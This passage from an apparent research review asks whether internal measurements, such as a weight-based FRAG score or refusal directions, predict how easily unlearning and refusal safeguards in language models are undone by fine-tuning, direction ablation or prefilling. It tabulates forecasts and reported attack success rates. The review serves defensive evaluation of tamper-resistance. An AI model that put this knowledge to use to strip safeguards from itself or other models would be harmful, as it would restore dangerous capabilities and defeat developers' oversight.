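
*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to meeting that standard. It proposes a score, FRAG, that needs only the original weights, the unlearned weights and some sample text. FRAG relies on the gradient for a weight W_ij in a matrix W being proportional to x_j, the activation of the input that the weight multiplies. If that activation is close to zero on the attacker's training text, fine-tuning hardly changes the weight, so the change made by unlearning survives.

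For each weight, the method computes how much more its input matters on the forget set than on the retain set, and the reverse:

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain),

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / x_j(forget).

Suppose a weight of size 0.02 has an input activation of 4 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set. Then F is 0.16 and R is 0.0025, so a change to this weight should survive training on the retain set. If D stands for the squared changes that unlearning made to all the weights, the score is

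FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

It is high when unlearning changed mostly weights that matter for the forgotten text and left alone the ones that ordinary text uses.

Chen and colleagues computed the score for 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights and compared it with how much each model relearned when an attacker trained it on both the forget and the retain set. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 means a higher score always went with less relearning. The plain distance between the original and unlearned weights, which had been the best predictor in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, had a correlation of only −0.36. Chen and colleagues had designed one of the unlearning methods, FRP, around the same idea as the score. Without FRP, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for the distance.

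This is the best result so far for predicting relearning from internals. It held even under training on the forget set, which should have been a difficult case because it activates inputs that the argument assumes are silent. However, much of the correlation may come from the easy distinction between methods that delete selected weights, which score far higher, and methods that adjust many weights slightly. The paper acknowledges that the score ranks the second group only coarsely. For example, RMU had a slightly higher average score than NPO at both model sizes, yet it relearned more than three times as much. If six of the 24 remaining models were pruned and those six were the most robust, a score that only separated pruned models from the rest would already reach a correlation of about −0.75.

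The models in this test had learned facts about invented authors through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way can be easier to unlearn permanently than facts from pretraining. A smaller test used WMDP computer security questions and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The score correctly ranked three defended versions by vulnerability, with RMU the most vulnerable. However, the attacker trained only on the retain set, and the most resistant version had lost 12 points on MMLU.

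The score can be computed without running an attack, but Chen and colleagues report the correlations alongside attacks they had run themselves. A stricter test would be to publish scores for new models before another team attacks them.

### The predictions compared

The last row of the table comes from Xiao and colleagues' work on minor components.

| Internal finding or objective | Predicted weakness | Test | Outcome | Made in advance? |
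|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each defence protects a limited region, representation, attack length or link (Zloczower and colleagues) | Longer fine-tuning erodes it | Six defences on four models | More harmful in all 72 runs, though VAA on Zephyr stayed below 0.07 | Yes |
| Unlearning may depend on a few directions (Łucki and colleagues) | Removing them restores the knowledge | Three defended versions of Zephyr | Full recovery for RMU, partial for NPO and DPO | Yes |
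| The logit lens finds almost nothing in an RMU model (Łucki and colleagues) | None, if taken as evidence of removal | Four kinds of attack | RMU was the easiest of three defences to undo | The paper did not present it as a forecast |
| TAR and SEAM anticipate only fine-tuning (Kuo and colleagues) | Attacks without training | Ablation and prefilling | Ablation succeeded on most requests for SEAM and on 26–62% for TAR | Yes |
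| Hardened refusal anticipates only direction removal (Proud and Fram) | Fine-tuning | Six Qwen models | All gave way at the smallest budget measured | Tested as an open question |
| TAR separates harmful from harmless requests most clearly (Kuo and colleagues) | Models with less separation fall more easily | Plot of three attacked models | The order matched | No |
| Unlearning changed weights that ordinary text hardly uses (Chen and colleagues) | Models with low scores relearn more | 30 unlearned models | Rank correlation of −0.78 | The score needs no attack, but no outside team has tested it |
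| Relearning mostly reverses changes to dominant components (Xiao and colleagues) | Changes confined to minor components last longer | Two otherwise similar defences | Accuracy after relearning of 32.6% instead of 38.9% | Yes |

### What could make a prediction fail

An internal analysis can miss attacks that work through mechanisms it doesn't measure. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for refusal, fine-tuning still removed it. Rescaling can change how fast a model learns without changing its residual stream, so an analysis of the residual stream alone would miss that change. A measurement taken at release also describes the model only before an attack begins. The certificate that Rosati and colleagues call for would have to cover every path an attack could take from there.

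Most of these results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the ranking of attacks by success rate can change with model size. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments, prefilling doubled the success rate on an undefended model with 1 billion weights, from 15% to 30%, but raised it only from 13% to 20% on one with 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on larger undefended models. After the same kind of attack, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 for harmfulness, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. These tests suggest that larger models are no safer from tampering, but nobody has shown that the directions, components or scores that predict failure in small models also predict it in large ones.

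A wrong forecast would also matter more for a large model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 405 billion weights before and after removing their safeguards. The difference in dangerous capability grew with model size. To estimate that capability, they multiplied a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model with 70% accuracy scores 0.035 if it complies with 5% of requests and 0.63 if it complies with 90%. This score doesn't measure whether the model's answers to dangerous requests are correct. The team notes that a benchmark of realistic requests with expert answers doesn't seem to exist and could be dangerous to publish.

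Forecasts about proxy questions may not carry over to other tests of the same subject either. Che and colleagues compared their WMDP biology results with a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64. After the researchers accounted for this correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict how a model would do on the other test.
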